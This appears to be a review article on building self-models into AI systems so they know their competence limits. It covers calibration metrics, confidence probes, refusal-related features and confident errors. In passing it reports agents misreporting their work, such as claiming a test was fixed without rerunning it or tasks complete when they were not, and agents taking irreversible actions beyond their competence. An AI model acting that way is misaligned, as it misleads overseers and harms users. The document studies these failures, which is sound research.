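# Knowledge of competence limits as a reason to build self-models into AI

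## The argument for giving AI systems knowledge of their own limits

Every AI system handles some questions and tasks reliably and others badly, and the boundary between them is the system's competence limit. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer fluently on both sides of this limit, so a user cannot tell from the wording alone whether a question falls within it. Some researchers propose to remedy this with a self-model, a representation that a system has of itself and can use in reasoning or action. The self-model discussed here represents the system's knowledge and abilities. Advocates expect a system with one to judge its chances of being right more accurately, decline or hand off work it would get wrong, and say fewer false things. The proposal draws on the psychology of metacognition, the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking,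 and parts of it predate today's chatbots.

Suppose nurses at a hospital use an assistant built on a language model. A nurse asks for the usual adult dose of a common antibiotic, and the assistant answers correctly, as it almost always does with such questions. The nurse then asks for the dose for a premature baby with failing kidneys. The assistant's training data contained little on such cases, and it gets perhaps four in ten of these questions right, but it answers in the same assured tone as before.

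The hospital would want three things from the assistant here. The first is a sound estimate, near 40%, of the chance that its answer is right. The second is the right choice, which at 40% and with a baby's life at stake is to withhold the answer and send the question to a pharmacist. (Declining to answer or act is abstention; passing the question to a person, a tool or another system is deferral.) The third is a truthful report, in which the assistant doesn't invent a guideline or claim to have checked a reference it never opened. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Yale and the University of California, Irvine, describes the same need: a clinical system may have to say "I don't know" and direct the case to a clinician when evidence conflicts, patient information is missing, or the question lies outside its scope.

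A system can get one of these right and the others wrong. The assistant might produce an estimate of 40% and give the dose anyway, or it might send the baby's case to the pharmacist only because it sends every case there. A system can also misreport its work. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) gives an illustrative example of a coding agent (a language model that runs in a loop with tools) that edits a file, accidentally restores the original bug, and reports "Fixed the failing test" without running the test again. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes real agents that reported tasks as complete when the state of the computer showed they were not.

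### Four premises

Advocates rarely set the argument out step by step. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. A system that represents its own limits will be better calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it gives will match how often it is right.
2. Better estimates lead to better abstention and deferral.
3. Better estimates also lead to fewer false reports.
4. A self-model is necessary for these gains, or is the best way to get them.

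So developers should build self-models into AI systems.

Premise 1 concerns monitoring, which is assessing one's own thinking, and premise 2 concerns control, which is changing what one does because of that assessment. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) traces the distinction to the psychologists Flavell (1979) and Nelson and Narens (1990). In people the two usually work as a loop, as when a student who feels unsure of a chapter reads it again. Nothing guarantees this loop in a machine, and van Duijn and colleagues warn that a model may represent information about the quality of its answer without reliably acting on it. Premise 2 therefore needs its own evidence, even if the evidence for premise 1 is good. Premise 3 does too, since a system with a sound estimate can still misstate it.

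Premise 4 has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that a self-model is necessary for abstaining well, and a single system that abstains well without one would refute it. The weak version is that a self-model is the best way to abstain well, and testing it requires a comparison with methods that need fewer resources. For example, the hospital could train a separate program on the assistant's past answers, and this program could flag the question about the baby. The nurse would get the estimate and the handover, even though nothing inside the assistant represents the assistant itself. One could reply that the program is now part of the system, and that the two together have a self-model. This reply saves the premise, but it makes almost any quality check count as self-knowledge, so the advice to build a self-model would amount to little more than advice to check the answers.

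### The proponents

In the neuroscience review *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017) propose giving machines knowledge of their own limits. They distinguish the global availability of information within a system from self-monitoring, a system's capacity to obtain information about its own processing. Their example is a car's fuel light. When the light comes on, nothing else in the car changes, so the car drives past petrol stations even if it has a map of them. To make the best use of the light, they write, it would be useful for the car to have "a database of its own capacities and limits". A self-monitoring machine would keep a list of its subprograms, estimate how likely each is to succeed at various tasks, and update the estimates, for instance when a part fails. Most neural networks of the time did none of this. Dehaene and colleagues wanted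 to explain consciousness, but their advice about the car does not depend on their theory of it. They claim only that the database would be useful, not that it is necessary.

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) reach a similar recommendation in *Imagining and building wise machines* by considering what makes people wise. The eleven authors, who include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell, argue that wise people have both good rules of thumb and strategies for managing them. One of their examples is a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague after recognising that the colleague knows more about a patient's history. They argue that AI systems are weak at this, often making up an answer when they should admit ignorance and struggling to understand their own capabilities. In a preprint of the article, Johnson and colleagues (2024) describe metacognitive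 AI as able "to model its own computations and use that model to optimize subsequent computations".

Johnson and colleagues are more specific about safety in the published article, where they write that "appropriate self-models would help AIs anticipate failures". In the same sentence they list well-calibrated confidence and continual monitoring of performance as separate aids, whereas premise 1 treats calibration as a product of the self-model. Their opinion article reports no experiment that isolates what a self-model adds. They also concede that training on outputs alone could produce a system that often emulates a wise person's decisions without being metacognitively wise, which bears on premise 4. They consider the lack of metacognitive wisdom a shortcoming, but a hospital that cares only about the three things in the dosing case might be content with the emulation, provided it held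 up on unfamiliar questions.

Liu and colleagues group the expected benefits of metacognition under five headings: task performance and learning, reliability and trust, collaboration with people, fewer hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and interpretability. Several of these benefits closely match the premises. Better awareness of their own limitations can help models ask for assistance and abstain from questions beyond their knowledge, and better metacognition could reduce hallucination by correcting overconfidence. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the field has no agreed definition. Researchers use "metacognition" for anything from revising a draft answer to predicting success on a task. Evidence that prompting a model to reflect brings a benefit is therefore not evidence that a stored model of its abilities would bring the same one, and the list supports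 premises 2 and 3 more than premise 4.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that could send email, run commands and manage files, comes closest to claiming that agents need a self-model to know their limits. It reports that agents took irreversible actions affecting users without recognising that they had exceeded their competence, and concludes that they "lack the self-model required to reliably recognize when a task exceeds their competence". The study observed these failures, but the missing self-model is its explanation for them. In one case an agent had no concept of its own resource limits and would go on allocating memory indefinitely. A self-model might have stopped it, but so would a fixed memory quota, which requires no self-knowledge. The explanation is stronger for tasks such as answering a legal question, where it is harder to see how a fixed quota could identify a question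 as too difficult for the agent.

Other researchers have drawn a different conclusion from the same problem. *Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (2026) attributes many failures in deployment to agents that confidently begin work on requests they cannot resolve, and argues that a bare choice between acting and abstaining is too coarse for practical use. *AgentAbstain* (2026) measured how well 17 frontier models recognise when not to act, using 263 paired tasks in 42 simulated environments. The best agent reached 59.5% paired accuracy. Skill at abstaining was largely independent of skill at solving tasks, so more capable agents will not necessarily be more restrained. This result supports treating competence limits as a separate problem, but it points to training restraint as a separate objective, which a developer could do without building a self-model.

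### Scoring an estimate

Premise 1 is about calibration. A system is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise for every other confidence level. Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Suppose a system answers 100 questions, gets 66 right, and gives each answer a 66% chance of being right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help anyone find the 34 wrong answers.

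Flat lacks discrimination, the degree to which estimates separate successes from failures, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. For Flat every comparison is a tie, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

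The Brier score responds to calibration and discrimination together. For each answer, take the estimate p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and average the squared differences over all N answers:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. Flat scores 0.66 × 0.34² + 0.34 × 0.66², or about 0.224.

Two more systems give the same 100 answers as Flat and differ only in their estimates. Sorted assigns 90% confidence to 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 30% to the other 40, of which 12 are right. Inflated divides the answers into the same two groups but assigns them 99% and 90%.

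| System | Estimates | Calibrated? | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 66% for all 100 answers | Yes | 0.50 | 0.224 |
| Sorted | 90% for 60 answers, 30% for 40 | Yes | 0.82 | 0.138 |
| Inflated | 99% for the same 60, 90% for the same 40 | No | 0.82 | 0.287 |

Inflated has a worse Brier score than Flat, although its estimates carry far more information about which answers are wrong. In past results, answers it marked 99% were right 90% of the time and answers it marked 90% were right 30% of the time, so a developer can turn Inflated into Sorted from outside the model with a two-line lookup table. A lookup table can't show which of Flat's answers are more likely to be wrong, because Flat gives every answer the same estimate.

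The difference matters when the estimates are used to make decisions. Suppose the hospital's rule is to hand over any answer with an estimate below 50%. Flat hands over nothing and gives 34 wrong answers. Sorted gives 60 answers, of which 6 are wrong, and hands over 40, including 12 that it would have got right. Premise 2 therefore depends on discrimination at least as much as on calibration, so the argument needs premise 1 to cover both. A self-model that improved only calibration would fix the part of the problem that a lookup table can often fix already.

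AUROC's weakness is that it depends on the mix of questions. If a test combines simple sums with unanswerable trivia, a crude sense of what looks hard is enough to earn a high score. A system's skill at the task also complicates comparisons. Some researchers therefore use meta-d′, a measure from psychology that Liu and colleagues describe as relating the informativeness of confidence to performance on the task itself. Dividing meta-d′ by d′, which measures task performance, gives the M-ratio. A ratio of 1 means that confidence captures all the information that went into the answer, and a ratio below 1 means that some of it is lost.

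### Four meanings of "self-model"

In this literature, "self-model" has at least four meanings, ranging from weak to strong according to how much the system represents about itself.

The weakest candidate for self-knowledge is an uncertainty signal that affects behaviour. Something inside the system varies with its chance of being wrong and changes how it behaves, but the system has no estimate of that chance to report. Dehaene and colleagues mention typists who slow down after a mistake even when they don't consciously notice it. A language model that hedges more on obscure topics may have only this kind of signal. Researchers who study animals have long disputed whether such a signal counts as self-knowledge.

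A correctness estimate is the probability that an answer is or will be right, as stated by the system or extracted from its internals by engineers. A developer can score it, set a threshold on it, or show it to the nurse. It may concern one particular answer or, as *Agentic Self-Awareness* points out, the accuracy to expect on a question before any answer exists. If the assistant gets the baby's dose right four times in ten, its expected accuracy is 40%, even if one of those ten answers merits an estimate of 90%. Either kind of estimate can contain less information about the system than it seems to. A question about neonatal dosing looks hard for any model, and an estimate based only on that is a difficulty estimate, with no information specific to this assistant.

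A competence record is a stored account of the system's own successes by type of task. According to Dehaene and colleagues, children who learn arithmetic similarly know which procedures they can use, how fast each one is and how often it goes wrong. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes a version for AI agents. For each family of tasks, the agent keeps a Beta distribution, a curve over possible success rates whose shape depends on two numbers, in effect tallies of successes and failures. Only verified outcomes change the tallies, and the agent's own confidence is one of several features in the assessment. Unlike a correctness estimate, which lapses once the question has passed, the record persists, and people can inspect and correct it. This makes it the clearest case of an explicit self-model, which designers build as an identifiable part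 instead of leaving it implicit in what training produced. Its drawback is that it has no entry for a kind of task the system has never tried.

The strongest kind of self-model is a general representation of oneself as a system with certain abilities. A system can use it to work out how well it will do in a situation it has never met. The car in the fuel-light example would have what Dehaene and colleagues call "an integrated image of itself", including its location, its fuel consumption and the fact that it carries a map. It could then work out whether the next petrol station is within reach, even on a road it has never driven. The hospital assistant would need to combine the facts that it cannot see the baby's laboratory results, that it does badly on rare dosing problems, and that a pharmacist is on duty. Upreti and colleagues define an agent's self-model this broadly, as covering capabilities,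 knowledge boundaries and uncertainty. They judge the self-models of current agents "fragmentary", little more than confidence about single steps, and propose a "capability registry" to make them explicit.

The argument seems stronger than it is if "self-model" changes meaning partway through. A system clearly needs some information about when it is likely to fail in order to abstain at the right times, and if an uncertainty signal counts as a self-model, premise 4 is close to a truism. But developers are usually advised to build something much larger, such as a database, a registry or an integrated image. If an experiment shows that a model's stated confidence predicts its errors, that is a reason to use that confidence. It is a reason to build a registry only if the registry catches failures that the confidence misses.

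## How a language model estimates whether its answer is right

A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picking one, and repeating. This procedure doesn't produce a separate estimate of the chance that the finished answer is right. To get one, researchers can use the token probabilities, compare repeated answers, ask the model whether an answer is true, train it to predict its own success, or read its internal states. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried most of these methods in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), and later work largely builds on their results. Their models had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. Nearly all had been trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants.

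### Probabilities and repeated answers

The simplest case is a question with lettered options, where the model assigns a probability to each letter. If it puts 80% on B, then 80% is its estimate of the chance that B is correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest models were well calibrated in this format on a wide range of tests. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt contained a few solved examples.

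The format helps a great deal, though. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. A model can divide its probability sensibly among three names and still fail to recognize that all three are wrong. The hospital assistant needs the harder skill of recognizing when every answer it is considering is wrong, because nurses don't give it a list of doses that includes the right one.

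When a model answers in free form, its probability is split among different phrasings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". A low probability may therefore only mean that the answer can be phrased in many ways. Averaging over the answer's tokens gives a score that separates right from wrong answers to some degree, but the score is not a calibrated probability.

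Training a model to be an assistant can also distort its probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues tested a version of their model after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer and tends to concentrate probability on them. The model's calibration looked very poor, but raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities, to 2.5 largely fixed this on three different tests. With two options, this temperature lowers a probability of 99% to about 86% but keeps the model's answers in the same order of confidence.

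A developer can also ask a model the same question many times and see how much the answers vary. A model that has stored the fact should keep giving it, while one that is guessing should give different answers. Kadavath and colleagues drew 200 answers per question and computed their entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when every answer is the same. Entropy was lower on trivia questions that the model answered correctly. On programming problems, the method became less reliable as the models improved, because larger models wrote many different programs that all worked. The researchers concluded that entropy is not a robust measure of whether a model knows an answer.

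One variation is to reword the question instead of drawing more answers. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) compared several kinds of confidence score in 16 language models and found most of the models overconfident. The best-calibrated scores accounted for inconsistency when a statement was rephrased.

All these methods measure how strongly a model favors one answer. This helps identify wrong answers that come from guessing, but the methods can't distinguish a wrong answer the model gives 200 times out of 200 from a right answer it gives just as consistently.

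### Asking the model

Kadavath and colleagues also had their models check their own work. They sampled an answer, then put the question and the answer into a new prompt and asked whether the proposed answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to A. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated, although the largest model's estimates still noticeably separated right answers from wrong ones. With 20 examples, calibration was reasonable. Showing the model five of its own answers to the same question before it judged one of them helped further on short-answer tasks, but less on code and long mathematical solutions. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers in general, and this gap widened with model size.

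P(True) requires less self-knowledge than it seems to. As Kadavath and colleagues point out, it concerns a fact about the world, whether a certain answer is correct. Anyone could have proposed the answer, and a language model usually has no explicit way of telling whether it wrote a given text. The models were better at judging answers from smaller models than their own, but this is what one would expect if the same gaps in knowledge that produce a mistake also make it hard to spot. P(True) is therefore closer to fact-checking than to introspection, although a model checking its own answer is limited by the same training data it relied on to write it.

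P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is a model's estimate of whether it can answer a question correctly, made from the question alone before it generates an answer. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer each question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data. They then added an extra output to the model and trained the whole network to predict the labels. P(IK) is therefore trained to match the model's expected accuracy on a question, which in odd cases is a misleading measure of what the model knows. If the question is to name a composite number between 1 and 100, a model that picks numbers in that range at random will be right about 75% of the time, so its P(IK) should be about 75% even if it doesn't know what a composite number is.

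On trivia questions held back from training, the largest model's estimates were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. The researchers then tested the same predictor on tasks it had never trained on, and compared it with one trained on four of the five tasks, all but the school maths problems.

| Test | AUROC / Brier score after training on trivia only | AUROC / Brier score after training on four tasks |
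|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Missing word in a story | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

A predictor can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated, as the arithmetic results show. After training on trivia alone, the predictor ranked sums the model could do above sums it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score was worse than on trivia because its probabilities were inaccurate. On the missing-word task its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for answering "50%" to every question. It gave low estimates throughout that task, even for passages the model could complete.

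On most new tasks the predictor was underconfident, which in a hospital would mean needless handovers. But on the school maths problems, which neither predictor had trained on, training on more tasks turned underconfidence into overconfidence. A developer therefore can't tell in advance which way to correct the estimates on a new kind of task, and needs marked answers from that task to find out.

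P(IK) did carry over to some situations outside its training. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the largest model gave a P(IK) of 18%. With a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in the prompt, P(IK) rose to 78%. Hints for maths problems also raised P(IK). Good hints raised it more than bad ones, though bad hints partly misled the predictor.

P(IK) might only estimate how difficult a question is, so Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with different training data. Each model gave a P(IK) about six percentage points higher to questions that only it could answer than to questions that only the other could. The estimate therefore contains some information about the particular model, but the gap is small, and the comparison doesn't show whether another model could predict correctness equally well.

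### Reading the hidden states

Unlike training P(IK), fitting a linear probe doesn't change the model. As a model processes a text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is correct. *LUMOS* (2026) gives a typical recipe. The first step is to run many questions through the model, each once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one, and record the hidden state at the last token in each layer. The next is to fit a probe for each layer that predicts which answers are correct, and keep the layer whose probe does best on questions set aside for this comparison.

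Probes can also work before the model has answered. An early example, *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024), placed probes at the last token of a question to distinguish questions a model could answer from those it couldn't. Their accuracy rose quickly from the early to the middle layers, so the model seems to need some computation to produce this information. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues trained such probes on trivia questions in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on quite different sets of factual questions, and did better than the models' stated confidence. Where a model replied "I don't know", the reply correlated strongly with the probe's score.

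The approach also works for code. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a program would pass its tests before the model had written any of it, with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone, a useful baseline because long prompts tend to describe hard tasks, gave 0.657.

Prompt length is a weak baseline, however. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made a stronger comparison. Its probe read the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, in cases where no answer had yet appeared. The probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for surface features of the text. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. More importantly, a second language model trained to read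 the visible text did better than the surface features, and across questions the hidden states did not beat every such model. A good probe score is therefore weak evidence of privileged access, meaning access to information that an outside observer with similar resources couldn't get.

A probe can predict well from information that the model itself does not use. Testing whether the model uses it requires changing the internal signal and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

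### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of experiment on Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a large number of "features", many of which correspond to something people can recognise. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

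Across all four entity types, some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones. These features were clearest in the middle layers. One known-entity feature responded to "Michael Jordan", while an unknown-entity feature responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and to "Turquoise Submarine", a made-up Beatles song.

The researchers then turned the features up and down. With the unknown-entity feature turned up, the smaller chat model declined almost every question in a set about unknown entities and also declined one about a famous basketball player. With the known-entity feature turned up, it invented facts about a nonexistent player named Wilson Brown. This second effect was modest on average, and all the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The unknown-entity feature worked partly by reducing attention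 to the name in the later parts of the network that retrieve facts about it.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, before any training as an assistant, and the same features controlled refusals in the chat model. Apparently the model forms them while learning to predict text, and later training connects them to the words "I don't know".

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced more of its steps. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. An unfamiliar name makes these features more active, and the model declines to answer. A familiar name activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan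 plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it replies that it can find no record of him. Anthropic's plain-language summary of the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), reports that activating the "known answer" features made the model answer quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

The same switch can fail without tampering. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were weakly active, presumably because the name was familiar. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. It also declined without intervention when they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

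This account is incomplete. The Transformer Circuits Thread study needed interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity, and turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse a question about Michael Jordan. Ferrando and colleagues also warn that their findings may be specific to recalling facts. Still, interventions in several models had similar results, which is good evidence that these models contain an uncertainty signal that affects their behavior.

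The signal responds mostly to how familiar the subject is. In the dosing example, the antibiotic's name will be familiar, but the assistant lacks the right dose for that baby. If the assistant has a mechanism like Claude's, the drug's name will push it towards answering when it should hold back.

A language model may have better information about whether its answer is right than it uses. Ferrando and colleagues looked at questions that an earlier Gemma chat model had answered rather than declined, and found another feature that predicted which answers were wrong, with an AUROC of 0.732. This feature was most active on text about unknown or undisclosed things. When the researchers asked a Gemma 2 model directly whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for entities it knew nothing about.

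### What models learn from predicting their own accuracy

If useful information goes unused, training might teach the model to use it, as happened with P(IK). Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what models learn from such training. They used ten small open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) and multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without writing out any reasoning. They divided each set of questions by topic, so a model might train on surgery and pharmacology and be tested on ophthalmology.

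The multiple-choice format let the researchers calculate two quantities exactly. Accuracy on a question is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Output consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

Output consistency = 1 − H / log M, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here M is the number of options, pᵢ is the probability of option i, and H is the entropy. Consistency is calculated without using the correct answer, and is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability.

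Before training, the researchers asked each model to state its chance of being right as a percentage. Across models and tests, these percentages had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy, which is practically none. The researchers then trained a probe, together with a small set of added parameters, to predict the model's accuracy, and the correlation on the test topics rose to 0.73. Training doesn't account for all of this rise, because the first figure is based on the models' stated percentages and the second on the probe's predictions. The trained network also lost the ability to answer questions, so the estimate comes from a modified copy of the model that predicts the original's performance.

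The 0.73 also covers two different results. On arithmetic, the estimates followed accuracy. For one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, their correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On the medical questions, they correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The training had rewarded only accurate predictions of accuracy, but on unfamiliar medical topics the network's estimates in effect measured how concentrated its answers were.

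The two quantities differ when the model is confident in a wrong answer. Suppose a question offers four doses and the correct one is C, but much of the model's training text repeats an outdated guideline that gives B. The second row below shows this question, and the other two rows show different questions.

| Question | Probability on the correct option | Probabilities on the other three | Accuracy | Output consistency |
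|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known fact | 97% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Outdated guideline | 1% | 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Half-remembered fact | 40% | 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.40 | 0.08 |

An estimate that follows consistency is equally high for the well-known fact and the outdated guideline. If the hospital hands over anything below 50%, the pharmacist would see the half-remembered question but not the outdated dose. Drawing more answers doesn't help, since B comes up 97 times in 100. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking for P(True) wouldn't help much either, because there is an 86% chance that all five would be B. Yax and colleagues found that the trained estimate was far too high on many medical questions where Qwen3.5-9B reliably chose a wrong option. The estimate also never fell below 25%, the level of blind guessing, although accuracy on many questions was lower.

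The researchers suspected that arithmetic went so much better because its test questions were closer to the training questions. The held-out arithmetic questions were easy multiplications, and the training set contained easy additions and harder multiplications, which are closer to them than surgery is to ophthalmology. Two checks supported this explanation. When models were trained on arithmetic, their estimates tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine questions. And across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the nearest training questions, the more the estimate resembled consistency rather than accuracy (a correlation of 0.49).

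The order of learning fits this too, since the estimates came to follow consistency early in training and accuracy later. On science and medicine, the later gains were limited to questions in the training set. The researchers also moved the probe to the middle of the network to test whether it was picking up consistency only from the final layers, where the model computes its answer probabilities. The estimates still followed consistency, but they largely stopped tracking accuracy.

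Yax and colleagues describe these as two forms of metacognition. They call consistency tracking first-person because the network reads a property of its own internal state. It can do this for any question, which would explain why the network learns the skill quickly and can apply it to new subjects. Accuracy tracking resembles third-person metacognition because the network learns from examples how well the model does on certain topics, as a colleague could by marking its past answers.

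This division complicates the argument about self-models. The part that most resembles introspection cannot detect confident errors. The other part can, but it resembles a competence record and covers only the kinds of question already recorded. An outside observer could also copy it more easily. Yax and colleagues speculate that combining the two would come closest to the best achievable self-knowledge.

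Yax and colleagues suggest that this limit exists because a model has no access to the truth, only to what it absorbed from its training text, and it can absorb a falsehood as firmly as a fact. People may be in a similar position. The paper cites an experiment by Caziot and Mamassian (2021) in which people's confidence in their perceptions followed self-consistency more closely than accuracy. Yax and colleagues also compare complete self-knowledge to a map that has to contain a full drawing of itself, and suggest that a finite system may lack the room for it. This argument is less persuasive, because although it may rule out a perfect account of a system's limits, a hospital could still use a far less complete one, such as a note that the assistant is bad at neonatal doses.

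### Whether internal states mark confident errors

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, they argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether its answer is true. For example, a model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, rather than Honolulu, because training text mentions him and Chicago together so often. They argue that this error looks like ordinary recall inside the model.

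To test the idea, Cheang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 factual prompts. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's output changed. If the output changed by more than the average for correct answers, the error depended heavily on what the model had learned about the subject, and they called it an associated hallucination. They called the other errors unassociated.

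Unassociated errors were easy to detect. In the Llama model, a probe on the last token separated them from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, and the probability of the answer's tokens did so with an AUROC of 0.86. For associated errors, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.69, and token probability was no better than chance at 0.49. Training the model to refuse also worked less well for associated errors. After training on unassociated errors, the model declined 82% of new questions that led to such errors, but also 29.5% of the questions it would have answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it declined only 33% of new questions that led to associated errors.

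These results don't support an unqualified "no" to the question in the paper's title. Of the Llama model's 8,787 errors, 84% were unassociated, and its internal states distinguished those well from correct answers. An AUROC of 0.69 is poor but better than chance. The results also depend partly on how associated errors are defined, because the study selects errors that resemble correct recall in one respect and then tests whether they resemble it in others. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this about their attention measurements, and they point to other interventions that independently gave the same result.

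The narrower claim, that models have little internal warning of errors that come from strong associations, is much better supported. It fits the Karpathy case, where a familiar name suppressed the refusal, and the medical questions on which trained estimates followed consistency. These errors also matter more than their 16% share suggests. They made up only about 1% of errors on the least popular subjects but 29% on the most popular, which are the ones people are likely to ask about.

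A good overall score is therefore poor evidence that an estimator catches confident errors. Suppose an estimator separates correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93 and from associated errors with an AUROC of 0.69, and that 84% of errors are unassociated. Its overall AUROC is 0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69, or about 0.89, which is slightly better than P(IK) on trivia or the probe for code. Either of those could be just as weak on associated errors, and readers couldn't tell from the published scores.

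In the experiments of Yax and colleagues, estimates followed accuracy closely when the test questions were near the training questions. Cheang and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the same kind of prompt, but the probes did badly on associated errors. Part of the reason may be that a simple probe trained on 2,000 examples can learn less than a network retrained on 100,000. The errors may also differ in kind. Mistakes in arithmetic come in patterns, so a model's results on some multiplications help predict its results on others. A false association between Obama and Chicago is specific to that case, so it doesn't help the estimator predict where the model will place somebody else's birth.

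If this is right, the remedy depends on the error. An assistant that is confidently wrong about neonatal doses in general could learn this from its marked answers, and so could anyone who keeps a record of them. An assistant that has absorbed one outdated guideline for one drug probably could not discover its error this way. Cheang and colleagues recommend external checks, such as looking up the answer in a trusted source, and it is hard to see what else would work for an isolated falsehood. However, neither group tested models that reason at length before they answer, and such a model might notice that the dose contradicts something else it has learned.

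## How well AI systems predict success on whole tasks

The estimates discussed so far concern single answers. Developers now also give AI systems whole jobs, and they want to know beforehand how likely the system is to succeed. Suppose the hospital asks its assistant to review a patient's medication and draft a new prescription. The assistant has to open the right record, read the laboratory results, check the drugs against one another, calculate a dose and fill in a form. If the job takes 12 steps and each independently goes right 95% of the time, all 12 go right only 54% of the time. An assistant that judges the job by how easy each step looks will greatly overestimate its chance of success.

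Multiplying the steps together isn't reliable either, because an agent can notice a mistake and go back. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that long tasks usually have many valid routes, so there is often no clear answer to whether a single step was correct. It therefore compares the agent's confidence at every step with the final outcome. The confidence at step t should satisfy

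cₜ ≈ P(Y = 1 | hₜ)

where Y is 1 if the agent eventually completes the task, and hₜ is everything that has happened so far: the instructions, the agent's actions and what its tools returned. The outcome also depends on things outside the model, such as whether the laboratory system is working that day.

Training adds another difficulty. A model learns facts from text, and the familiarity signal that Ferrando and colleagues found seems to form in the same process. Much of an agent's skill comes later, from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. This can make a model much better at programming without ever giving it a description of the improvement.

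In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) call the chance of completing a task P(IS), for "probability that I succeed", by analogy with Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK). Their example task is fixing a bug through a series of file edits, commands and test runs.

### Predictions before the work starts

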